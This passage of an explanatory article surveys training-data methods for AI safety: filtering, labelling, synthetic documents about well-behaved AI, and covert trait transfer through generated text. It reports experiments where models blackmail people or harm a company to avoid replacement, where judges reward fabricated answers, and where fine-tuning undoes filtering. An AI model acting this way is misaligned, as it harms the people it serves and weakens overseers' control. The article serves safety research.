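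Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. Models trained with token removal needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as those treated with RMU, a leading method for making a trained model unlearn a subject. Models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much as those treated with RMU, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The reason for this difference is unclear, because the two studies used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods, and one measured how well models predicted text while the other tested them on exam questions. With every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining to recover, and the decline was steepest for RMU.

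Even a small increase in labeling errors made filtering much less effective when the researchers randomly flipped some decisions of the best token classifier, which already disagreed with the original labels about 11% of the time. Lowering the threshold for removing text can compensate for a poor classifier, because it removes nearly all of the medical text and a large model can still learn other subjects from what remains, but it also makes the model somewhat worse at everything.

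Nobody knows whether filtering will keep getting more effective as models get larger. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. In that case, the 500 documents left in the earlier example could be enough to teach it.

### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

A model trained on filtered data can still use the removed facts when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore recover much of the removed information if it is public.

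Circuit breaking did prevent models from using the abstract, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then put the information in the prompt.

This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, a version connected to a database of the removed material. Other users would get the same model without the database. A company that releases its model's weights can't control access in this way.

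### Labeling bad text instead of deleting it

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked whether developers should keep unwanted text and mark it as bad. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to prevent three faults. They scored toxicity with a classifier trained on human judgments, found personal information with a set of rules and a trained name recognizer, and used an exact checker to count violations of the style guide for the programming language Python.

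Conditional training puts one of two markers before every sentence or line of code, depending on whether its score passes a threshold. The model learns to predict the text that follows each marker, and developers then start generation with the "good" marker. Ideally, the model's output then has the same distribution as data filtered at that threshold. Unlike with filtering, the model also learns from the bad text, including the vocabulary, grammar and facts it shares with good text.

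Overall, conditional training best balanced avoiding the faults with preserving other abilities. It lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also did well, with the best score for code style. It was the only method that matched ordinary pretraining on a programming test when the model had 100 attempts per problem. On other measures, however, filtering reduced the model's abilities more than any other method in the personal information and code experiments.

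Korbak and colleagues also tested reward-weighted regression, which multiplies the loss on each sentence by exp(reward/β). The method barely reduced the faults and made the model considerably less capable, even though these weights define the reward tilt and in theory lead to the right optimum.

The comparison between labels and filtering wasn't entirely even, because the filter dropped whole documents based on their average score, while the labels applied to single sentences. The researchers found that labels worked substantially better at this finer scale, and Rathi and Radford later found that filtering does too. Some of the labels' advantage may therefore come from their finer scale.

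Labels also worked better the earlier the researchers introduced them. The score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with labels from the halfway point, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. These results don't show that labels beat RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because their runs did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

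Later results for labels are mixed. Google had some success reducing toxicity in its model PaLM 2 by labeling only a fraction of the pretraining data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two other labeling schemes on a billion-parameter model. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, the schemes lowered toxicity from 41 out of 100 to 22 and 19. On Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings chosen to provoke toxic text, they lowered it only from 31 to 28 and 30.

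### The case for keeping bad examples

A model trained on little toxic text may not recognize it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic documents made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it. This can make it harder for developers to steer the model away from toxicity later.

Li and colleagues tested this idea by adding bad data. They trained models on a fixed amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for its abusive content, up to a quarter of the total data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts some of a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as the model writes. The table gives toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts and loss on ordinary web text.

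| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

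The model trained with 4chan posts started out much more toxic than the one trained without them, but it was the less toxic of the two after every treatment. The difference was largest for DPO and smallest for supervised fine-tuning. Steering worked best when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the data.

Li and colleagues think that when a network has more concepts to represent than internal dimensions, rare concepts have to share directions with others. Steering a model trained on little toxic text away from toxicity would then disturb unrelated abilities. They expect a model trained on more toxic text to represent toxicity more separately. Consistent with this, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity recognized toxic text better after training with 4chan data, but only by about one percentage point on average.

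The steering results look less impressive when the models are compared at similar loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave almost the same loss (2.85 and 2.88), and the clean model was then slightly less toxic on these prompts. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model was still clearly less toxic, scoring 8 against 20. Li and colleagues also attacked both models with 200 adversarial prompts. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance. The DPO result is stronger evidence, because toxicity fell by more than half with hardly any difference in loss.

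O'Brien and colleagues largely accept the argument as it applies to tendencies. They tested models that another group had trained on data with harmful content filtered out, and found that the filtering didn't consistently make the models harder to corrupt through fine-tuning. But they doubt that the argument extends to knowledge, since a model can refuse to explain how to make a weapon without knowing how.

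Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. After token removal, a model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. After document filtering, a model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

The researchers suggest that this is because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is harder to recognize because toxic text mostly uses familiar words in a different way. The explanation also implies that filtered models should have trouble distinguishing topics within the removed subject, and the researchers confirmed that they were worse than unfiltered models at telling neurology from infectious disease. Developers can therefore teach a filtered model to refuse the whole subject, but they will find it harder to make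 it refuse only part of it.

Labels would be a poor substitute for deletion when the text contains dangerous facts. The model would still learn the facts, and anyone with its weights could start a prompt with the "bad" marker or fine-tune the model to ignore the markers. Keeping labeled examples of rudeness or deception is less risky, since the model could probably work out the behavior anyway. Developers can also influence a model's tendencies by adding examples of good conduct, such as stories about AI systems that behave well, as well as removing or labeling bad ones.

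## What can written or generated examples supply that selection cannot?

Written examples can teach a behavior that the source data never shows, which filtering and reweighting can't do, but the result depends on who wrote them. In several experiments, small amounts of written text changed models far more than filtering did, though the changes were sometimes fragile. Generated text can also pass on traits of the model that wrote it, and nobody can find those traits by reading the text.

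### Filling a gap in the source

Suppose developers add written examples with the distribution s to a source p, so that the written examples make up a share ε of the data. The new source is

p′(y) = (1 − ε) · p(y) + ε · s(y)

Because p′(y) is at least ε · s(y), the importance weight q(y)/p′(y) is at most q(y)/(ε · s(y)). The weight is now finite wherever the written examples have nonzero probability, even where p is zero. If the written examples follow the target exactly, no weight exceeds 1/ε, which is 100 when their share ε is 1%.

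Developers often don't need the weights. If the agent's original training requests all arrived during the day and night-time requests appear only in written examples, a flexible model can learn the night-time responses from those examples even if their share is small. Written examples are less effective where the source already covers the situation. If 1,000 old examples show the agent acting on a certain request and 100 written ones show it asking first, the model that best fits all of them asks only about 9% of the time.

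Whoever writes the night-time responses must also decide whether the agent should wait for approval or act before the servers overheat. If the writer doesn't know what happens to the servers, writing more examples won't make the agent any more likely to be right.

### Where does the added information come from?

People can write the examples, but this is slow and expensive. A stronger model can write them faster, though imitating an outside source can damage a model's other abilities. The model being trained can also write the examples with a set of principles in its prompt, and then be trained on the results without the principles.

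It may seem that a model can't learn anything from itself, but the principles add information. Let C be their text. If the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, Bayes' rule gives

π(y | x, C) / π(y | x) = P(C | x, y) / P(C | x)

The left side is the importance weight of a response y when the target is the model with the principles in its prompt. The right side measures how strongly y indicates that the prompt contained those principles. Prompting therefore reweights the model's own outputs without sampling and scoring them. If a response has a one-in-a-million chance without the principles and an even chance with them, a filter needs about a million samples from the unprompted model to find it once, while the prompted model needs about two.

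In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared selection with this kind of synthesis on nearly the same data. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in invented scenarios that tempt it to. They generated similar scenarios, had Claude respond, and used a language model judge to keep about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted. Training on those transcripts lowered the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the learned reward from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well, which the researchers attribute to the reward being poorly calibrated on such cases.

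The researchers then added principles about honesty, openness and deference to human decisions to the prompt while Claude wrote the responses, and removed those principles before training. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%. The assistant resisted in both datasets, but with the principles it more often discussed the ethics of its choice instead of just ignoring the opportunity. Claude would probably have written most of the transcripts that the filter kept anyway, so training on them changed it little.

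In examples less like the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the tempting scenarios. Most of the benefit came from the last writing step, in which Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's document on Claude's intended character) and rewrote the answer. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

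### PolicyAlign, step by step

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea of putting principles in the prompt into a complete training method. The method starts from a written safety policy and needs no model answers or human comparisons.

A stronger language model, such as GPT-5.4, receives the policy and writes requests that would violate it, with varied topics, severity and wording. A filter then looks for requests on which the policy makes a difference. For each request, the model in training writes one response without the policy, and a copy of it writes another with the policy in its prompt. The score is

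(average log-probability per token of the first response) − (average log-probability per token of the second)

with both averages computed by the model in training, without the policy. If its typical token probability is 0.8 for its own response and 0.2 for the policy-guided one, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. A score near zero means that the model already behaves much as the policy requires. PolicyAlign keeps the requests with the highest scores.

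In the final step, the model in training (the student) responds to these requests without the policy in its prompt. At each token, the copy that has the policy in its prompt (the teacher) computes probabilities for the next token, and training reduces KL(student ‖ teacher). Suppose a request is for help with fraud, and the student begins with "Sure" 90% of the time and "I can't" 10% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities are 5% and 95%. The divergence at that point is about 2.4, and training lowers it by making "Sure" less likely.

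PolicyAlign sits between the two approaches that developers usually contrast. The student learns from its own fresh samples, as in reinforcement learning, and for a fixed teacher the objective has the same optimum as KL-penalized reinforcement learning with β = 1 and the reward

r(x, y) = log(π(y | x, C) / π(y | x))

where π is the starting model. PolicyAlign thus avoids training a separate reward model, but it still relies on a judge, namely the model's own interpretation of the policy. If the model misunderstands the policy, the student learns the misunderstanding.

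Wu and colleagues compared their method with several others, including GRPO with a reward model whose prompt included the policy. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The attacks include plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, which disguise such requests to get past a model's safeguards. The harmless requests look dangerous.

| Method | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered | Average on knowledge, science and math |
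|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
| Policy in the prompt only | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
| Fine-tuning on written safe answers | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
| GRPO with a reward model | 7.5% | 82.0% | 43.6% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

PolicyAlign blocked only slightly more attacks than the learned reward did, but refused fewer harmless requests. The two other models tested showed the same pattern. Fine-tuning damaged general abilities the most, perhaps because the stronger model had written the training answers.

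The trained student resisted attacks much better than the original model did with the policy in its prompt, which is surprising for a method that imitates a prompted model. This is probably because the teacher, a slowly updated average of the student's past versions, also improves, so the policy is given to a better model as training continues. Repeated training on curated outputs compounds the effect of each selection in a similar way.

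Selection still matters, because the model blocked 88% of the attacks in one set of jailbreaks when the filter chose the requests, but 74% when the same number were chosen at random. All the tests used single text messages and a clear policy, but Wu and colleagues note that real policies may be long, ambiguous or partly in conflict.

### Adding accounts of well-behaved AI

Models learn from web text how an AI is expected to behave, as well as facts about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether changing this text changes a model's choices. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text.

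The first model used unfiltered data. For the second, the researchers used a list of key terms to remove most discussion of AI, and the list flagged 9.3% of the documents in the main phase. The other two used unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the aligned or the misaligned option. The synthetic documents included research papers, news articles and film plots, and usually explained why the AI rejected the other option.

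The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, a model designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The researchers generated an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind for every one of the 2,671 questions based on articles. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to see whether the effect would extend to them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

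| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI from the training data. A model trained on the filtered data has seen almost no examples of an AI making such choices, so it has little to learn from. Adding the good examples gave about the same result whether the data was filtered or still contained the bad examples from the web.

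Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on extra examples of misaligned AI also chose it less often than the unfiltered model, which resembles the result for toxic forum posts.

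The documents can be added near the end of base training. Adding 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% led to 15.2% misaligned choices after fine-tuning and DPO, close to the 13.2% from ten times as many tokens spread over all of pretraining. Scores on seven tests of general ability fell by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points, though some fell further. With documents throughout pretraining, the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55%.

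Each question offers two options, so guessing would score 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% may therefore reflect guessing more than a tendency toward bad behavior, and picking the better of two options is easier than behaving well during a long task. The researchers trained each model only once. They also never trained a model against a learned reward, so their experiment can't show whether the documents could replace that training.

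The held-out questions also resemble the others, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same format and on related dangers. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that much of the effect comes from the similarity between the documents and the test. Consistent with that guess, the models improved much less when Tice and colleagues instead used classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion.

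### Does the effect survive reinforcement learning?

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a stronger model. It trained a model similar to its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same documents, then put it through reasoning training that included reinforcement learning with exact checkers but no safety training.

On the original two-option questions, training on documents about aligned AI still gave the best results and training on documents about misaligned AI the worst, but the differences were smaller, and they mostly vanished on more realistic tests. In conversations, models trained on either kind of document did about equally well, and at least as well as a model trained on neither. On agentic tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment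 may make the subject more prominent to a model, whichever choice the AI in the text makes.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had more lasting success training models on texts about Claude's constitution and stories in which an AI behaves well. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The advantage persisted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

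The two results may be compatible, because Anthropic rewarded the same conduct that its documents promoted, while OpenAI rewarded only correct solutions. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning. They don't expect the documents to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating.

A reward can also teach good conduct broadly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved OpenAI models on dozens of tests of beneficial behavior, including tests on subjects not used in training. Neither company has reported directly comparing such rewards with training on documents.

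### Explaining what the examples mean

Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained certain tastes in cheese as a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained the same tastes as a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements of those tastes, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

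The cheese statements fit both explanations, just as the daytime requests fit both accounts of what the agent should do at night. The documents supplied the missing information.

The researchers then applied the method to agents that could harm a company or its staff to avoid being replaced. They wrote a specification that explains, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. Training on documents about the specification and then on ordinary conversations lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. With enough data, this fine-tuning worked as well on Qwen3-32B as training that included the documents, so for that model the documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed.

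Some models trained on bare rules cited those rules to justify harmful actions. Explaining the reasons for the rules helped prevent this. In Qwen2.5-32B, it happened 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules, and 2% with explanations.

### How little it takes to undo the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few later examples can override a great deal of text. They invented a world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by a charter of fair rules or by the lowest price. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where both principles led to the same choice. When the two principles later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

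When 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) instead favored the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. Those 164 were the only assignments that distinguished the two principles, which helps explain the drop. But real fine-tuning data could easily contain 2% of examples that conflict with the developers' intentions. The change was also hard to notice in conversation, because the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

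Rules that appeared in the documents but not in fine-tuning carried over only in part. GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53% of the time with documents about the charter and 19% of the time without them. The benefit shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents' worked examples of those rules, so some of the benefit came from the examples.

The documents' effect also depended on the training that followed. In a smaller model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same assignments without written-out reasoning. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and caution that AI companies may have better methods.

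Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) also reports mixed results for documents. The researchers spent weeks without good results before documents improved Gemini 3 Flash on most of their safety tests. Example conversations were more reliable and improved the model on all of them. A stronger Gemini model wrote these conversations with a list of desired traits in its prompt.

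Another worry, raised in the essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, is that a capable future model may recognize such documents as fabricated, since no other text refers to them, and come to distrust its developers. A reply to the essay proposes telling the model openly that the stories are synthetic. It cites a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues in which such training worked about as well when a document's source seemed unreliable. That evidence comes from current models, so it doesn't settle what more perceptive ones would do.

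### Inserting judgments into the text

Developers can also add short judgments to existing text instead of adding whole documents. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Safe Data* with a method they call Safety Reflection Pretraining. They split each pretraining document into segments of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels each segment either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category, and the label is inserted right after the segment. An unsafe label is followed by a signal to stop writing. Fine-tuning uses the same format, so the finished model keeps checking its own output as it writes.

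The verdict comes after the passage, unlike the labels in conditional training, so the model learns to produce the verdict itself. The new information is the classifier's verdicts, which may include mistakes.

The researchers added judgments because a model can learn harmful behavior from harmless text. They demonstrated this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects, where stating that a drug causes heart failure counts as a useful warning, but naming a drug to someone who asks how to cause heart failure counts as harmful. They trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of the data, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then attacked them.

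After a filter removed every harmful example from the training data, the model still gave harmful answers in 31% of attacks that supplied the first word of its reply, and in 43% after fine-tuning on harmless data. It had learned to reverse the warnings left in the data. Rewriting the harmful examples as descriptions of dangerous behavior led to higher rates, 43% and 62%. Removing the warnings along with the harmful examples cut both rates to nearly zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. Adding safety reflections to the filtered data gave rates of 8% and 2%, with 75% accuracy on safe questions.

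The researchers also trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text. It resisted attacks better than a model with the same ordinary safety training but no reflections. It also resisted attacks that manipulate the input better than SafeLM, a public model of the same size that relies on filtered and rewritten data. But SafeLM had different post-training, so the controlled evidence against filtering comes from the artificial world. The method is meant for models that attackers can reach only through a company's interface.

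### Patterns that no single example reveals

Synthetic data can teach a model something nobody intended, even when every example is good. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and generated conversations in which it did so sensibly. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The conversations rarely included clear requests, so always asking fitted them well.

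The team now has a language model read examples in batches and list recurring patterns, then counts each pattern in a larger sample. This can reveal, for example, that too many answers open with sympathy. The method works for patterns that a reader can describe.

Other patterns seem to have no describable content. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through unrelated data, an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to the trait. A student trained on the numbers named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with harmful tendencies also passed those on through numbers.

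In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) showed that ordinary sentences can carry such a preference too. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano in its prompt that it loved a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed any words related to the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and, for comparison, a further copy on paraphrases from a model without that prompt.

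The first copy named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than the comparison copy did, and eagles 11 points more often. The effects for elephants and wolves were only 2 to 3 points, and the effect for owls could have been chance. The sentences had nothing to do with animals, but when the researchers used sentences that insult dolphins or eagles, the effects were about the same, at 18 and 13 points. A check found that the teacher had softened the insult in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases.

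A preference for dolphins is harmless. Gisler and colleagues also tested only one model and did not have people check the paraphrases. But if their result extends to harmful traits, a reviewer could approve every sentence and a model trained on the text could still learn the trait.

### Why teacher and student must share a base

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. In a simplified version, the teacher is the base model after a small change t to its parameters. For a given input, let the matrix J describe how the base model's output changes with each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about Jt. Suppose a student starts from the same base and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. That step is a positive multiple of JᵀJt, and its component along t is proportional to

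t · JᵀJt = |Jt|²

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on inputs about any topic never moves the student away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, and usually moves it closer.

If the student has a different base model, a different matrix replaces the first J, so the product can have either sign. Gisler and colleagues call the evidence on transfer between different base models mixed. One study found some transfer, but traces of the trait remained in the text, where a filter might catch them.

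The theorem covers a single small step and a teacher whose parameters have changed. In the animal experiments, many teachers differed from the student only in their prompts, and training took many steps, so the theorem doesn't fully explain those results.

### Searching for the hidden signal

If the content of an example doesn't reveal the trait, its effect on the model might. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributes to a behavior. A common estimate is

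(gradient of the loss on the example) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on the behavior)

where H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. The score is high when learning the example would also make the behavior more likely.

In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of this idea on number sequences, using three small models and three animals for each. The best method, EK-FAC, approximates H⁻¹. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing the highest-scoring sequences quickly eliminated a preference for dogs but worked much less well for elephants. In OLMo-3-7B, scoring whole sequences was almost useless for every animal except dogs. Scoring single tokens was more dependable, but the benefit still varied widely, and the researchers found no consistent explanation.

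Another method, excluding certain tokens from the loss, usually worked better. If teachers with different favorite animals always write their most probable next token, their texts differ only at a few "divergence tokens". Excluding these tokens removes most of the effect. But finding them requires comparison teachers with other traits, and attribution requires examples of the behavior to look for. Developers therefore have to suspect a particular trait before they can use either method.

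Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to find a trait that nobody has named. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same base model separately on datasets generated by one teacher, such as code, mathematics and dialogue, and records how each dataset changes the model's parameters. The datasets require different skills, but the teacher's trait should change the parameters in much the same way each time.

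STIFLE therefore looks for the most consistent direction of change instead of the largest. It calculates S⁻¹m, where m is the average change and S measures how the changes vary between datasets. Suppose three datasets change the model by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 along the trait's direction and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill's direction. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so it points mostly toward the skill. Dividing each average by its variance (0.02 for the trait and 10.7 for the skill) gives 50 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, so the result points mostly toward the trait.

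Developers can then amplify this direction in the model and see which topics appear in its output, or remove the direction from the trained parameters. Egan and colleagues report that amplifying the direction revealed animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without any information about them, and that removing it suppressed the preferences with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

The method always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret it. A teacher's harmless writing habits might be just as consistent as a harmful trait. The proof also assumes the trait is unrelated to the skills being taught. A tendency to cut corners in programming could violate that assumption, because it would appear most strongly in the datasets with the most code.

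### Judging the author as well as the text

A content filter can still catch a dangerous recipe or an openly deceptive answer, but it can't rule out that model-written text is unsafe for training a student model built on the same base model. Developers therefore also need to know which model wrote the data and to test that model directly, as Gisler and colleagues recommend.

This matters most for methods in which a model teaches itself. In PolicyAlign, teacher and student come from the same checkpoint, so the student would already have any hidden trait in that checkpoint, and the training has no obvious way to remove it. The danger is greater when developers train a fresh copy of the base model on data from a later version that has picked up a bad tendency. A teacher from another model family would probably reduce this risk, but the student may lose more of its existing abilities by imitating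 it.

A student model trained against a learned reward writes its own samples, so it doesn't imitate another model's text. But if an AI supplies the preferences, it may still pass a hidden influence to the student. Weckbecker and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Magistrali and colleagues in which a similar influence spread through binary preference labels, which record only which of two responses a model preferred.

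## Does selecting data avoid exploiting the judge's mistakes?

Selecting data doesn't avoid exploiting the judge's mistakes, because a filter favors the same overrated outputs as reinforcement learning. A single round of selection limits how much more common those outputs can become. But this limit applies only to the selected data, and a model trained on that data can still behave in ways that none of the examples show.

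### A rare answer that fools the judge

Suppose a model answers medical questions and a learned reward, the judge, scores the answers. Out of 10,000 answers, 9,000 are vague, 999 are good, and one gives dangerous advice backed by invented citations. The judge correctly gives each vague answer a 0 and each good one a 1. The dangerous answer should get a −10, but the judge gives it a 2 because of its citations.

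| Distribution | Vague | Good | Fake | Judge's average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reward tilt, β = 1/3 | 30.5% | 68.1% | 1.4% | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Reward tilt, β = 1/5 | 5.0% | 82.7% | 12.3% | 1.07 | −0.40 |
| Reward tilt, β = 1/10 | 0% | 4.3% | 95.7% | 1.96 | −9.52 |
| Filter, top 10% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Filter, top 1% | 0% | 99% | 1% | 1.01 | 0.89 |
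| Filter, top 1%, applied twice | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | −10 |

At their base rate, fake answers lower the true average by only 0.001. As β falls, the true average first rises, because good answers replace vague ones, and then collapses as fake answers replace good ones. The judge's average rises throughout. Filtering twice does as badly as a strong tilt. Filtering once does much better, though this example favors it because good answers happen to fill almost exactly the top tenth.

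### Over-optimization in experiments

Having people grade a model throughout training would be very expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimized a language model against them with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning. With both methods, the score from the gold model first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller reward model kept rising.

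With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Under the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores.

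Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal scores from the smaller reward model, the methods looked much more alike and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score, so selection was no safer in this experiment.

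Random errors in the judge can't explain the fall. If the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, a fixed fraction of any gain in score is real:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half of the gain in score is real, and true quality keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues think the fall in true quality comes mainly from outputs unlike those the reward model trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

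Later work found the same problem without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues also found no clean rule for how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in true reward grows in proportion to

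√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the base model. The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimization mostly exploits the judge's errors. If the number of comparisons is the limit, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for example from 600 to 130 billion.

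They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The rule fit well for both best-of-N and reweighting the base model's samples toward the reward tilt. A plain logarithm of M fit almost as well in several cases, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form.

Developers can make selection less aggressive with soft best-of-N, which draws one of the N candidates with probability proportional to exp(score/β) instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that this reduces over-optimization, especially when the judge is poor. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that it can keep the true reward near its peak as N grows.

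### A cap on harm

The best argument for selection is that one round of filtering limits the damage from any mistake, including mistakes nobody knows about. Since a filter that keeps the top fraction q caps every weight at 1/q, any kind of harm that is never negative satisfies

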